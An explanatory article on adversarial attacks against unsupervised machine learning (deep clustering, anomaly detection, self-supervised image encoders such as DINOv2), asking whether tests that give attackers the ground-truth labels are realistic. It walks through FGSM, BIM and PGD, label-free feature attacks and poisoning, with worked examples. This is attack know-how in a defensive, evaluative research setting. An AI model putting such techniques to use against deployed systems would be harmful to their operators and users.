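# Attackers who know the data and its labels: how realistic a threat model for unsupervised systems?

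## What does it mean to attack a system that learns without labels?

In supervised machine learning, people label every training example with the correct answer, and the system learns to reproduce those labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines unsupervised learning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as training on unlabelled data. An unsupervised system looks for structure in that data: groups of similar items, items unlike the rest, or compact numerical descriptions of items, called representations.

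Systems that learn without labels have adversaries, such as malware writers who don't want a security firm's software to group their new program with malware the firm has already studied. Researchers test for this by playing the attacker themselves, so they have to decide what the attacker knows. *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, 2022) objects that the tests of RUC, a method for making image clustering robust, implicitly assumed an attacker who has the whole data set and the correct label of every image. The people who run a clustering system often have no such labels. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviews 86 papers and finds that the attacker's knowledge of the target greatly affects how well an attack performs.

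### Clustering, anomaly detection and self-supervised learning

Clustering divides a collection into groups whose members resemble one another. Apple's Photos app uses it to sort pictures by person. Neural networks turn each face and upper body into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists. The user may name the groups afterwards. Only the grouping is unsupervised, since Apple trained the face network on pictures labelled with people's identities.

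In deep clustering, a neural network learns both the features and the groups. According to *A Survey on Deep Clustering* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the network first converts an item into features. A standard clustering algorithm can then group the features, or a further layer of the network can give each item a probability for each cluster and assign it to the most probable one. Those probabilities matter to an attacker because they show how close an item is to changing groups.

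Anomaly detection looks for items that deviate from normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) gives the monitoring of card payments and logins as everyday examples. It formally defines an anomaly as an item whose probability density under normal behaviour is at or below some threshold. Often there are no labelled anomalies, and the few that exist seldom cover all the ways in which something can go wrong. The usual approach is therefore to model normal data and flag whatever departs from the model.

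Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. The language models behind chatbots, for example, start by learning to predict the next piece of a text. For images, a common task is to match altered copies. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and adjusts the network to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. This needs no labels, because the program keeps track of which copies came from the same image. Many recent deep clustering methods build on this technique.

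### Labels return when researchers score the result

Researchers usually test a clustering method on a data set that people have already labelled. They hide these ground-truth labels during training, then compare them with the resulting clusters. *Ensemble of Unsupervised Deep Learning for Clustering Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) does this strictly, using no labels in training or in tuning settings. In *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, Gagolewski (2022) was a little less strict, using the labels to set the number of clusters that each of ten algorithms had to find. An operator with truly unlabelled data would not have that information.

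Three scores are the most common in this work, and higher is better for all three. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information an item's cluster gives about its class, relative to the average information in the clusters and the classes. It runs from 0, when the cluster gives no information about the class, to 1, when the clusters and classes coincide. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs of items on which the clusters and classes agree, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart, and then corrects the count so that unrelated groupings score 0 on average. A grouping worse than chance can score below 0.

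Clustering accuracy (ACC) is the share of items that are correct under the best one-to-one matching of clusters to classes. It needs a matching because cluster numbers are arbitrary: "cluster 2" has no more to do with dogs than with horses until someone pairs them. Suppose that an algorithm sorts 300 photos, 100 each of cats, dogs and horses, into three clusters, with the following result (the counts are from an example of Gagolewski's, the animals are added):

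| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Dogs | 21 | 40 | 39 |
| Horses | 39 | 39 | 22 |

There are six ways to pair three clusters with three classes. Pairing cats with cluster 1, dogs with 2 and horses with 3 counts 50 + 40 + 22 = 112 photos as correct. Pairing dogs with cluster 3 and horses with 2 instead gives 50 + 39 + 39 = 128. No other pairing does better, so ACC is 128/300, or about 43%. Taking the largest number in the table first, then the largest that remains, would give only 112. Researchers therefore use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

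A score of 43% is close to the worst this clustering could have got. The other four pairings make 68, 85, 103 and 104 photos correct. The average over all six pairings is exactly 100, a third of the photos, so the best pairing must get at least that many right.

The same holds for any number k of clusters and classes. Each cell of the table appears in one k-th of all pairings, so the average score over all pairings is 1/k, whatever the numbers in the table. ACC takes the best pairing, so it can never be lower than 1/k. Gagolewski proves the bound slightly differently, using k pairings that together cover every cell once, and shows that a clustering reaches it by spreading each class evenly over the clusters. Rescaling the score so that 1/k becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1 reduces the 43% in the example to 14%. NMI and ARI are both about 0.03 on the same table. Neither involves matching,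 so *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports them next to ACC as a cross-check.

The floor on ACC holds only if the researcher fits the matching again after the attack. Suppose an attack on a perfect clustering of cats, dogs and horses moves every cat to the dogs' cluster, every dog to the horses' and every horse to the cats'. With a new matching, ACC is still 100%, and NMI and ARI are still 1, because the groups are intact and only the cluster numbers have changed. With the matching from before the attack, ACC is 0. In a system with ten clusters and ten classes, an ACC of 5% after an attack can therefore only come from an old matching, and it is not directly comparable with an ACC from a new one.

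### What counts as damage without labels?

An attack on a supervised classifier succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from the label. That definition has no obvious counterpart where there are no labels. An operator with unlabelled photos cannot point to the correct cluster for any of them, and the same photos may be sensibly grouped by person, by place or by season. Ground-truth labels pick out one of these groupings, which the operator may not care about. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, state that "misclustering" is not well defined in the way that misclassification is, and so they define it before describing their attack.

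The usual substitute is to compare the clustering after the attack with the clustering that the same algorithm would have produced without it. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) proposed a distance for this that several later attacks adopted or adapted. It compares two tables, one for the clustering before the attack and one for the clustering after it. Each table has one row and one column per item, with a 1 wherever two items share a cluster and a 0 wherever they do not. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. In symbols, it is ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖, where Y and Y′ record which item is in which cluster before and after the attack.

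For instance, suppose four items a, b, c and d form the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, and an attack moves c into the first cluster. This changes three pairs, because c is no longer grouped with d and is now grouped with a and b. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the distance is √6, or about 2.4. The calculation uses no labels, and renumbering the clusters without moving any items would give a distance of zero.

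The distance measures change, which is not always harmful. In the example with the animals, the best matching leaves 172 of the 300 photos in the wrong cluster before any attack, and pushing one of those to another cluster may well correct it. Chhabra and colleagues, in their work on deep clustering, deal with this by assuming that most items start in the right cluster, since there would otherwise be no reason to attack. That seems fair for the strongest image-clustering models on standard test sets, but it is harder to justify for data whose clusters nobody has ever checked.

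The same idea applies to other unsupervised systems. For an anomaly detector, we can record whether an item's anomaly score has crossed the alarm threshold. For a self-supervised model, which outputs a list of features, we can measure how far the features have moved.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues adapted a threat-modelling scheme from supervised learning to clustering, and their version is still a convenient way to compare attacks.

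Attackers' goals differ in which items they want to affect, either particular ones (a targeted attack) or any (an indiscriminate attack), and in what kind of harm they want to cause. An integrity violation changes how some items are grouped but leaves the rest of the clustering mostly unchanged, as when a malware author hides a sample in a harmless cluster. An availability violation spoils the clustering as a whole. A privacy violation extracts information about the people in the data.

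The attacker's knowledge has four items:

- the data, either all of it or a part;
- the feature space, meaning how the system turns a raw item into numbers;
- the algorithm, including how it decides on the final set of clusters;
- the algorithm's parameters, such as its starting values.

An attacker's capability is what they can alter. In the cases that Biggio and colleagues study, the attacker can add a limited number of items to the collection. They point to malware researchers who gather samples with honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose. Anyone can send a honeypot a few files without seeing the rest of the collection, so being able to add data does not imply knowing the data. The attacker may also be limited in how far they can modify each item, since malware that no longer runs is useless to its author.

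With these pieces in place, an attack becomes an optimisation problem:

> maximise the expected value of g(A′; θ), with θ drawn from μ, subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A)

A is the set of items the attacker starts with, and A′ is the same set after manipulation. Ω(A) contains every version the attacker can produce, so it represents the attacker's capability. θ is a full description of the system, including its data and algorithm. The attacker may be unsure of θ, so μ is a probability distribution that represents the attacker's beliefs about it. The function g measures how well A′ serves the attacker's goal if θ is true. For an availability attack, g could be the distance between clusterings from the previous section.

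In this scheme, an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the target uses may do less damage than one who does. Suppose the attacker thinks the target is 70% likely to use algorithm P and 30% likely to use Q. One set of poisoned items would do 10 units of damage to P and 2 to Q, for an expected damage of 7.6. Another would do 6 to P and 9 to Q, for an expected damage of 6.9. The attacker picks the first set. If the target actually uses Q, the attack does 2 units of damage, while an attacker who knew this would have picked the second set and done 9.

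An attacker has perfect knowledge when μ puts all its weight on the true description, θ₀. The expectation then reduces to g(A′; θ₀), which the attacker maximises. Biggio and colleagues derive their attacks under this assumption, as a worst case.

Researchers describe an attacker's partial knowledge with two distinctions that are easy to confuse, one about the model and one about the data. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker has neither and sees at most the model's outputs, which may be the probability for every cluster or only the final assignment. An attacker without the actual data set may gather a surrogate from a similar source, for example by running a honeypot. The attacker can also train a surrogate model, build the attack against it, and hope that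 the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on supervised learning, adds that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the training data, since a system that tells animals apart must have been trained on pictures of animals.

NIST defines "white-box" more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The narrower sense is more useful for unsupervised systems, because anyone can download a published model's weights without seeing the data it was trained on. NIST would call that attacker "gray-box".

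The timing of the attack also matters. Poisoning means adding or changing data that the system learns from or clusters. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a trained system handles it wrongly. Biggio and colleagues argued that only poisoning applies to clustering, because a traditional clustering algorithm has no test phase. It groups a collection of data and starts over when the collection changes. Deep clustering does have a test phase, because its operators train a network once, freeze it, and pass new images through it. An attacker can therefore alter a single new image without touching the training data.

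### The missing fifth item

Biggio and colleagues' four items of knowledge do not include ground-truth labels. Their data set contains only the items themselves, x₁ to xₙ. *Wild Patterns* uses almost the same list of knowledge for supervised learning, but its data set pairs each item with its label, so an attacker who knows the training data also knows the labels. A researcher who carries the phrase "the attacker knows the data" over to unsupervised learning can therefore assume that the attacker knows the labels without arguing for it.

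It is clearer to count the labels as a fifth item and ask about them separately. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists a different fifth item, feedback, which means the classifier's answers to the attacker's queries. Those answers are the system's own output and may be wrong.

Unlike the other four items, ground-truth labels play no part in what a clustering system does. Data, features, algorithm and parameters together determine the clustering, so an attacker who has all four can compute it, and the effect of any manipulation on it, without labels. Researchers use labels later to evaluate the system. Labels help an attacker who wants to lower ACC, NMI or ARI, because they show which items the system currently has right and which changes would count as errors. An attacker who only wants to change the output can run a label-free attack, which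 treats the system's own answer for the unaltered item as correct.

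## Where does the assumption of an attacker who knows the labels come from?

The standard attacks on supervised classifiers have a label in their formula. Researchers who use these attacks on a clustering model have to choose what to use as the label, and the true label is the obvious candidate. Chhabra and colleagues raised this problem about RUC, which Park, Han and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning*. The "robust learning" in the title means learning from training labels that may be wrong. Resistance to attackers was an extra finding from one short experiment.

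### How RUC retrains a clustering model

RUC is an add-on for existing clustering models. Park and colleagues mostly used it with SCAN, a deep clustering model that was among the most accurate at the time. RUC treats the cluster that SCAN assigns to each image as a pseudo-label, which is a model-generated label that may be wrong.

It first separates credible pseudo-labels from doubtful ones. One rule keeps a pseudo-label if SCAN's confidence in it is above 99%. Another keeps a pseudo-label if it agrees with those of the 100 most similar images, with similarity measured by a separate self-supervised network. On STL-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, 93% of the pseudo-labels that passed the confidence rule were correct, compared with 81.4% of all SCAN's pseudo-labels.

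RUC then trains two new networks, using the credible pseudo-labels as labels and treating the other images as unlabelled. The networks correct each other's labels as they learn. RUC also uses label smoothing to discourage the networks from becoming overconfident. With ten clusters, it gives half the weight to the pseudo-label and spreads the other half over the remaining nine. Retraining required no true labels and raised accuracy on STL-10 from 81.4% to 86.7%.

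### The robustness test

Park and colleagues tested robustness on STL-10 only, with two attacks from supervised learning. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image in one step:

> x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, θ is the network's weights and y is a label. J is a loss, which is high when the network gives y a low probability. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of defences for image classifiers, uses cross-entropy for J, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

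The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. It also clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. Park and colleagues used five steps of equal size.

Two features are enough to show what y does. Suppose a model has two clusters, A and B, and calculates a score z = 4x₁ − 6x₂ for each item. The probability of cluster A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An item at (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.8, so its probability of being in A is 69%.

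If the attacker sets y = A, the loss is −log(0.69) and its gradient is −(1 − 0.69) × (4, −6), or about (−1.24, 1.86). The signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the item moves to (0.4, 0.3), where its score is −0.2 and the model puts it in B. If the attacker sets y = B instead, the gradient is 0.69 × (4, −6), both signs flip, and the item moves the opposite way:

| | Item | Probability of A | Cluster |
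|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.5, 0.2) | 69% | A |
| FGSM with y = A | (0.4, 0.3) | 45% | B |
| FGSM with y = B | (0.6, 0.1) | 86% | A |

So the label decides the direction of the attack. If the model is right to put the item in A, an attacker gets the same result from the true label as from the model's answer. If the item belongs in B, the model is wrong, and an attacker who uses its answer corrects the mistake by accident, while one who uses the true label makes the model more confident in its wrong answer.

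BIM with five steps of 0.02 would end at the same points as FGSM, because the gradient's signs never change in this simple model. In a deep network, the signs can change from one step to the next, which is why repeated steps usually work better.

### How much robustness did the test show?

Park and colleagues plot accuracy against ε, and their text gives only the ranking. RUC kept SCAN's accuracy higher under both attacks. In the conference version (2021), they also compared RUC with other methods for correcting pseudo-labels, and RUC again did best.

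RUC starts 5.3 percentage points ahead on unaltered images, so its higher accuracy under attack doesn't by itself show that it loses less to the attack. *VLM4Cluster* (2026), a comparison of image-clustering methods on 15 data sets, measures scores after an attack separately from the share of the original score lost. Methods that use language as well as images generally scored higher after an attack than methods that use images alone, but they lost a broadly similar share of their original scores.

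Park and colleagues attribute RUC's robustness mainly to label smoothing, which prevents overconfidence and makes the gradients smaller. Neither effect is enough on its own. In the example above, halving both of the model's weights lowers its confidence from 69% to 60% and shrinks the gradient by about a third, but the gradient's signs stay the same, so FGSM still moves the item to the same place in cluster B. For smoothing to help, retraining must also move the boundaries between clusters further from the images. It may well do so, but lower confidence doesn't show that it has.

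### The criticism in 2022

Chhabra and colleagues criticized earlier work on robust deep clustering for using attacks designed for supervised learning, not defining a threat model, and not checking whether attacks transfer between models. In a footnote, they give RUC as the example of a missing threat model. They also make their objection about the data set and the labels there, and add that the implied attacker uses supervised white-box attacks.

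They are right that Park and colleagues never describe an attacker. They are also right about white-box access, because FGSM needs the gradient, which depends on the weights. The tutorial for PyTorch, a machine learning library, also describes FGSM as a white-box attack.

The claim about the data set is weaker, because the FGSM formula contains no image other than the one being altered. Someone with the weights, a single photo and a value for y could run it.

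Chhabra and colleagues also describe RUC as a method that retrains on adversarially altered images. That appears to be a mistake, because RUC trains with ordinary changes such as cropping, rotation and recolouring, and the FGSM and BIM attacks appear only in its evaluation. Since RUC was not trained to withstand these attacks, there is less reason to expect that it will.

Their own threat model assumes that the attacker knows the data set but not the labels or the model's weights. They defend this assumption as common in attacks on traditional clustering, but later list it as a limitation because many real attackers could not meet it. Their attack still cut RUC's accuracy on STL-10 from 87% to 30%. The two studies limit the size of the changes differently, so the results are not directly comparable. But an attacker's knowledge is only part of what makes a test hard. One or five gradient steps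 may be a weak attack even with full knowledge of the model, and a defence that passes such a test may fail against someone who knows less but searches more thoroughly.

### Which label did the attack use?

The most important part of the criticism, that the attacker has the true labels, depends on what y meant in the experiment. Park and colleagues define y once, when they describe their method, as the pseudo-label from the initial clustering model. Their appendix on the attacks uses y without redefining it. If y has the same meaning there, the attack used pseudo-labels and the attacker didn't need the true labels.

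However, the formula is standard in supervised learning, where y normally means the true label, and Park and colleagues may have copied it with that meaning. They had true labels for the STL-10 images and needed them anyway to calculate accuracy. In the README for their released code, they repeat the claim of robustness but give instructions only for training. The published description fits either reading, so the criticism is plausible but unconfirmed.

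The choice also affects what the test measured. If y was the true label, the attacker first had to translate it into a cluster number. The usual method is the matching used to compute ACC, which requires the true labels and cluster numbers of many images. In that case the attacker does need a good part of the data set, and it makes sense to make Chhabra and colleagues' two assumptions together.

If y was SCAN's pseudo-label, the test probably favoured RUC. SCAN's prediction for an unaltered image is the pseudo-label itself, so the attack always pushes SCAN away from its current prediction. RUC's accuracy is 5.3 points higher, so its predictions must differ from SCAN's on at least 5 images in 100. For those images, the attack pushes RUC away from a cluster it already no longer predicts, as in the last row of the table above.

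A third option is to use each model's own current answer as y. Both models would then face the same kind of attack, and the attacker would need neither true labels nor other images.

### Four places where labels can enter

To say that a study "uses labels" is too vague to show what its attacker knows. Labels can enter at four points:

- **Computing the attack.** The true label goes into the formula, for example as y in FGSM.
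- **Choosing what to attack.** A researcher may alter only the images that the model has clustered correctly, or try to move every picture of a dog into the cats' cluster. Both require knowing which images are which.
- **Tuning the attack.** Most attacks have settings, such as ε or the number of steps. A researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the one that lowers ACC the most has used the labels, even if the formula contains none.
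- **Scoring the attack.** Once the attack is final, the researcher compares the clusters with the true labels to see how much damage it did.

To reproduce an attack, a real attacker would need the labels only if the researcher used them to compute, choose or tune it. A study can therefore use labels to score an attack with ACC, NMI and ARI and still describe an attacker who has never seen them.

Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook, because scoring becomes tuning as soon as a researcher changes the attack in response to the score. Chhabra and colleagues mention that good settings for their attack, including the limit on the size of the changes, are difficult to find. An attacker without labels would have to search for them using some other measure, such as the number of images that change cluster.

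### What other studies of robust clustering assume

The assumption does not come from the older literature on attacking clustering algorithms. *Sonic* (2024), which presents a faster way to poison clusterings, describes how that work began with attackers who had perfect knowledge of the system and moved towards attackers who knew neither the algorithm nor its parameters. Even perfect knowledge, as Biggio and colleagues defined it, did not include the true labels.

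Nor did every early study of deep clustering make it. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering*, proposed a defence called ALRDC, which Chhabra and colleagues criticised together with RUC. ALRDC trains a second network to attack the clustering model, then trains the clustering model to resist it. The attacking network minimises

> ‖x̃ − x̂‖² + β‖δ‖ + γ Σ yᵢᵀŷᵢ

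where δ is the change that it makes to an image's features. The first term keeps the image that the model reconstructs from the altered features (x̂) close to the one that it reconstructs from the original features (x̃). The second keeps the change small. The third compares the model's cluster probabilities before the attack (y) with those after it (ŷ). If the probabilities for an image are 0.9 and 0.1 and the attack leaves them alone, its contribution is 0.82. If the attack changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the contribution falls to 0.26.

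Here y is explicitly the model's own output. Yang and colleagues also describe choosing β and γ by how much the third term changes, which doesn't require labels either. They use the true labels only to score the result with ACC and NMI.

ALRDC's attacker is unrealistic in a different way, since it alters the features inside the network instead of the image. Someone who uploads a photo can't set its features directly. Yang and colleagues use the attack mainly to find images that sit uncertainly between clusters, which doesn't require it to resemble a real attack. They also mention security as a possible benefit, and for that purpose the attack does need to be realistic. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked for more detail on the link between clustering and network security.

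The results also show that an attack may be less effective without labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack lowered one model's accuracy from 85.7% to 77.5%. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it raised the accuracy of another model, IDEC, from 58.3% to 59.8%. This is probably because IDEC had already put over 40% of the images in the wrong cluster, so pushing images out of their clusters corrected some of them.

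The defence worked less well against a new attack than against the one used in training. After ALRDC training, the first model scored 86.8% on clean digits and 87.1% under the original attack. When Yang and colleagues trained a new attack against the defended model, accuracy dropped to 80.2%, still above the undefended model's 77.5%. The new attack also had to make larger changes to the features. Chhabra and colleagues found in early experiments that ALRDC did not work well on more complex photos, including those in STL-10.

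Later studies assume several kinds of attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Deep Multi-View Clustering*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied models that combine several descriptions of each item, such as an image and its caption. They attributed the lack of earlier work to the absence of well-defined attack objectives, a difficulty created by missing labels. Their attack trains a network to generate the changes to the data. They report that the attack reduced clustering performance and that their defence was effective against it.

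*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Kernel Clustering* assumes a black-box attacker and uses reinforcement learning to find small changes that mislead algorithms which combine several measures of similarity. The attacker in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) acts only by altering a small part of the unlabelled training images. An attack of this kind would still need labels if it picked only images from one class.

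The ambiguity about y persists. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) trains a system that clusters requests for computing resources to withstand small changes to those requests. The stated goal is that a request should stay in the same cluster after the change, which involves only the system's own cluster assignments. PGD, a close relative of BIM, generates the changes using a loss that compares the system's output with "the true label". Given the goal, this most likely means the cluster of the unaltered request. A reader who took the phrase in its usual supervised sense would conclude that the attacker knows the correct class of every request.

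## How much do the true labels help an attacker who can compute gradients?

A fair way to measure how much the labels help is to compare two attackers with the same access to a model's weights, only one of whom has the labels. On current image models, the attacker without labels can do almost all the possible damage.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder from Meta that turns images into features for other programs to use. A small classifier they trained on these features got 96.3% of the test images right. Their attack pushed each image's features away from their original values without using the classifier. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, although a typical pixel changed by only about 1% of the brightness range. Using the true labels could have lowered accuracy by at most another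 0.1 percentage points.

They also tested segmentation, which assigns an object class to every pixel. DINOv2 produces one set of features for each small patch of an image and another for the whole image, so the attacker can choose which to disturb:

| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Label-free, on patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 |
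| Label-free, on whole-image features | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Aimed at the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Aimed at the segmentation model | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attacks in the last two rows use the classifier or the segmentation model but not the true labels, since they treat the system's own answer as correct. Knowing the exact task made attacks slightly stronger on that task and often weaker on the other.

Image retrieval is closer to an unsupervised system, because it finds similar pictures by comparing features, without a classifier. In a test on photos of Oxford buildings, the label-free attack cut the retrieval score from 82.1 to 0.6 out of 100. With the largest version of DINOv2, the score fell slightly less, from 85.2 to 7.4. A clustering algorithm could use the same features, but Pulfer and colleagues did not test one.

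### Replacing the true label with the model's answer

As the two-cluster example showed, when the model is right, FGSM gives the same result with the model's own answer as with the true label. The same is true of BIM, so the true labels can matter only for items the model already gets wrong.

In an attack with several steps, the attacker has to record the model's answer for the unaltered image and use it throughout. An attacker who updated the answer at every step would start pushing the image back as soon as it crossed into another cluster. Using the model's answers in place of true labels is common enough that attack software has it built in. In Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, the FAB attack uses the predicted labels if the user supplies none.

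Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) put the argument formally in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* An item can count as an error under attack only if the model had it wrong to begin with or if the attack can change the model's answer. So:

> error under attack ≤ error without attack + share of items whose answer the attack can change

The last term does not depend on the labels, and it is often the larger one. Uesato and colleagues cite an image classifier, trained to resist attacks, that was right on 87% of unaltered images and 46% of attacked ones. The attack added 41 percentage points to an initial error rate of 13%.

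They found that defenders need few labels too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a classifier trained on 4,000 labelled images was right 32.5% of the time under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images to the training data raised this to 54.1%. A classifier trained with labels for all the images reached 55.5%.

How much can the labels add for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy? Suppose an attack moves 80% of the items it targets and spreads them evenly over the other clusters. An attacker with labels targets only the items that the model has right. An attacker without labels has to target everything, and so corrects a few mistakes by accident. If a is the accuracy before the attack, s the attack's success rate and k the number of clusters, the accuracy after the attack is:

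> with labels: a(1 − s)
>
> without labels: a(1 − s) + (1 − a) × s/(k − 1)

Suppose an attack moves 80% of the items it targets into a different cluster. For a model with ten clusters and 90% accuracy, an attacker with labels targets only the correctly clustered items and reduces accuracy to 0.9 × 0.2 = 18.0%. An attacker without labels also moves 8 of the 10 items in every 100 that were already wrong. A ninth of those land in the correct cluster, so accuracy ends at about 18.9%. For a weaker model with 20 clusters and 43% accuracy, the attacker with labels reduces accuracy to 8.6%, and the attacker without labels reduces it to about 11.0%.

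The calculation assumes that the attack is equally good at moving right and wrong items, and that the researcher keeps the matching of clusters to classes from before the attack. The least realistic assumption is probably the even spread. When a model puts a picture of a cat among the dogs, the cats' cluster may well be its second choice, and a small push is most likely to send the picture there. The gap grows quickly if half of the wrong items that move end up in the correct cluster:

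| Model before the attack | With labels | Without labels, even spread | Without labels, half land correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy, 10 clusters | 18.0% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| 43% accuracy, 20 clusters | 8.6% | 11.0% | 31.4% |

So labels could help an attacker a good deal against an inaccurate model. The attack by Yang and colleagues that slightly raised IDEC's accuracy is an even more extreme case. IDEC had 58.3% of the images right before the attack. If the matching of clusters to labels stayed the same, the attack would have had to move wrong images at least 1.4 times as often as right ones, and more often still if some of those wrong images landed in another wrong cluster. That is plausible, because images near a boundary are both easier to move and more likely to be wrong.

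An attacker without labels can avoid most accidental corrections by pushing an item towards its least likely cluster under the model, instead of away from its current one. The least likely cluster is seldom the correct one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared the two directions on a supervised classifier for ImageNet, a large set of photos in 1,000 classes. BIM with the true labels reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 25.9%, while the same number of steps towards the least likely class reduced it to 0.7%. With changes an eighth as large, accuracy fell to 31.4% and 23.3% respectively.

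These attacks differ in direction as well as in their use of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the labels. But it shows that a well-chosen attack without labels can beat a standard attack that uses them. The advantage may be smaller with ten clusters than with 1,000 classes, because the least likely cluster is more often the correct one when there are only ten.

### Attacking the features directly

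An attacker can also dispense with cluster numbers and work on the features, as Pulfer and colleagues did. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, had earlier rewritten FGSM and PGD for this purpose. Let f(x) be the features of image x, and let d be a measure of the distance between two sets of features. Their one-step attack is:

> x_adv = x + α · sign(∇ₓ d(f(x), f(x + η)))

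Here α is the step size and η is a small change to the image. Their version of PGD starts from a random point x₀ in which every pixel is within ε of the original, then repeats:

> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ d(f(xₜ), f(x))))

The gradient is with respect to xₜ, and Π clips the result in the same way as BIM.

The attack uses the random start and η because the distance between an image's features and themselves is zero, the minimum possible. A smooth function has a gradient of zero at its minimum, so an attack that began at the original image would stay there.

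The two-cluster model from the FGSM example makes this concrete. Its score is z = 4x₁ − 6x₂, which we can treat as its only feature, and the item at (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.8. Using the squared distance, the gradient at a point with score z′ is 2(z′ − 0.8) × (4, −6). At the original item this is (0, 0). With ε = 0.1, two slightly different starting points give:

| Start | Gradient | End | Score | Cluster |
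|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.20) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | A |
| (0.51, 0.20) | (0.32, −0.48) | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.8 | A |
| (0.49, 0.20) | (−0.32, 0.48) | (0.4, 0.3) | −0.2 | B |

The attacks in the last two rows both move the feature by 1.0, but only one changes the cluster. An attacker who wants to change the cluster should therefore try several starting points, and can check the model's output to see which attempts worked, without any labels.

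Pulfer and colleagues' published pseudocode starts from the unaltered image. They use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two sets of features and also has zero gradient at the unaltered image. Since their attack worked, presumably either the program they ran added a random start or rounding errors made the gradient nonzero.

A targeted version moves an image's features towards those of a chosen second image:

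> x_adv = x − α · sign(∇ₓ d(f(x), f(x_target)))

An attack that moves one image's features toward another's doesn't need a random start, because the distance between their features is above zero unless they are already the same. The attacker needs one example of what they want to imitate. Someone who wants a picture of a cat to pass as a dog can find a picture of a dog by looking, without the data set's labels.

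### What Petrov and Kwiatkowska found

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders and one supervised network, all of similar design. One of their measures of an attack's success compares how far it moves an image's features with the distances between random pairs of unaltered images. After 50 steps, the median attacked image had moved further than the distance between 99.9% of such pairs, for all seven networks. After five steps, that share ranged from 14% to 99%, so testing only with a weak attack would have made the networks seem to differ in robustness far more than they did under a stronger one.

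They also used three measures that look at an image's surroundings:

- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose features are still closer to their own original than to any other image.
- Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked image is closer to a randomly chosen other image than to its own original.
- Overlap risk concerns pairs of images, each altered to resemble the other. It is the probability that the first image's original features are closer to the altered second image than to the altered first one.

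The next table gives the results for MoCo v2, one of the self-supervised encoders. The last column is for the same encoder after adversarial training, meaning further training on attacked images. Those attacks also used no labels and were designed to raise the encoder's own training loss.

| | MoCo v2 | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random pairs that are closer together than an attacked image and its original (50 steps) | 99.9% | 3.4% |
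| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 64.4% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier on unaltered images | 67.4% | 57.2% |
| Successful impersonations, 3 steps | 34.2% | 15.2% |
| Successful impersonations, 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.9% |

The low breakaway risk is compatible with the nearest-neighbour accuracy of zero. In a collection of 10,000 images, a risk of 0.254% means that about 25 other images are closer to the attacked image than its original is, and one is enough to make the nearest neighbour wrong. The low risk also suggests that the attack moves an image away from nearly everything, including its original. In clustering, an item far from every cluster may still be nearest to its old one, so a large movement of the features is weaker evidence of damage than a change of cluster.

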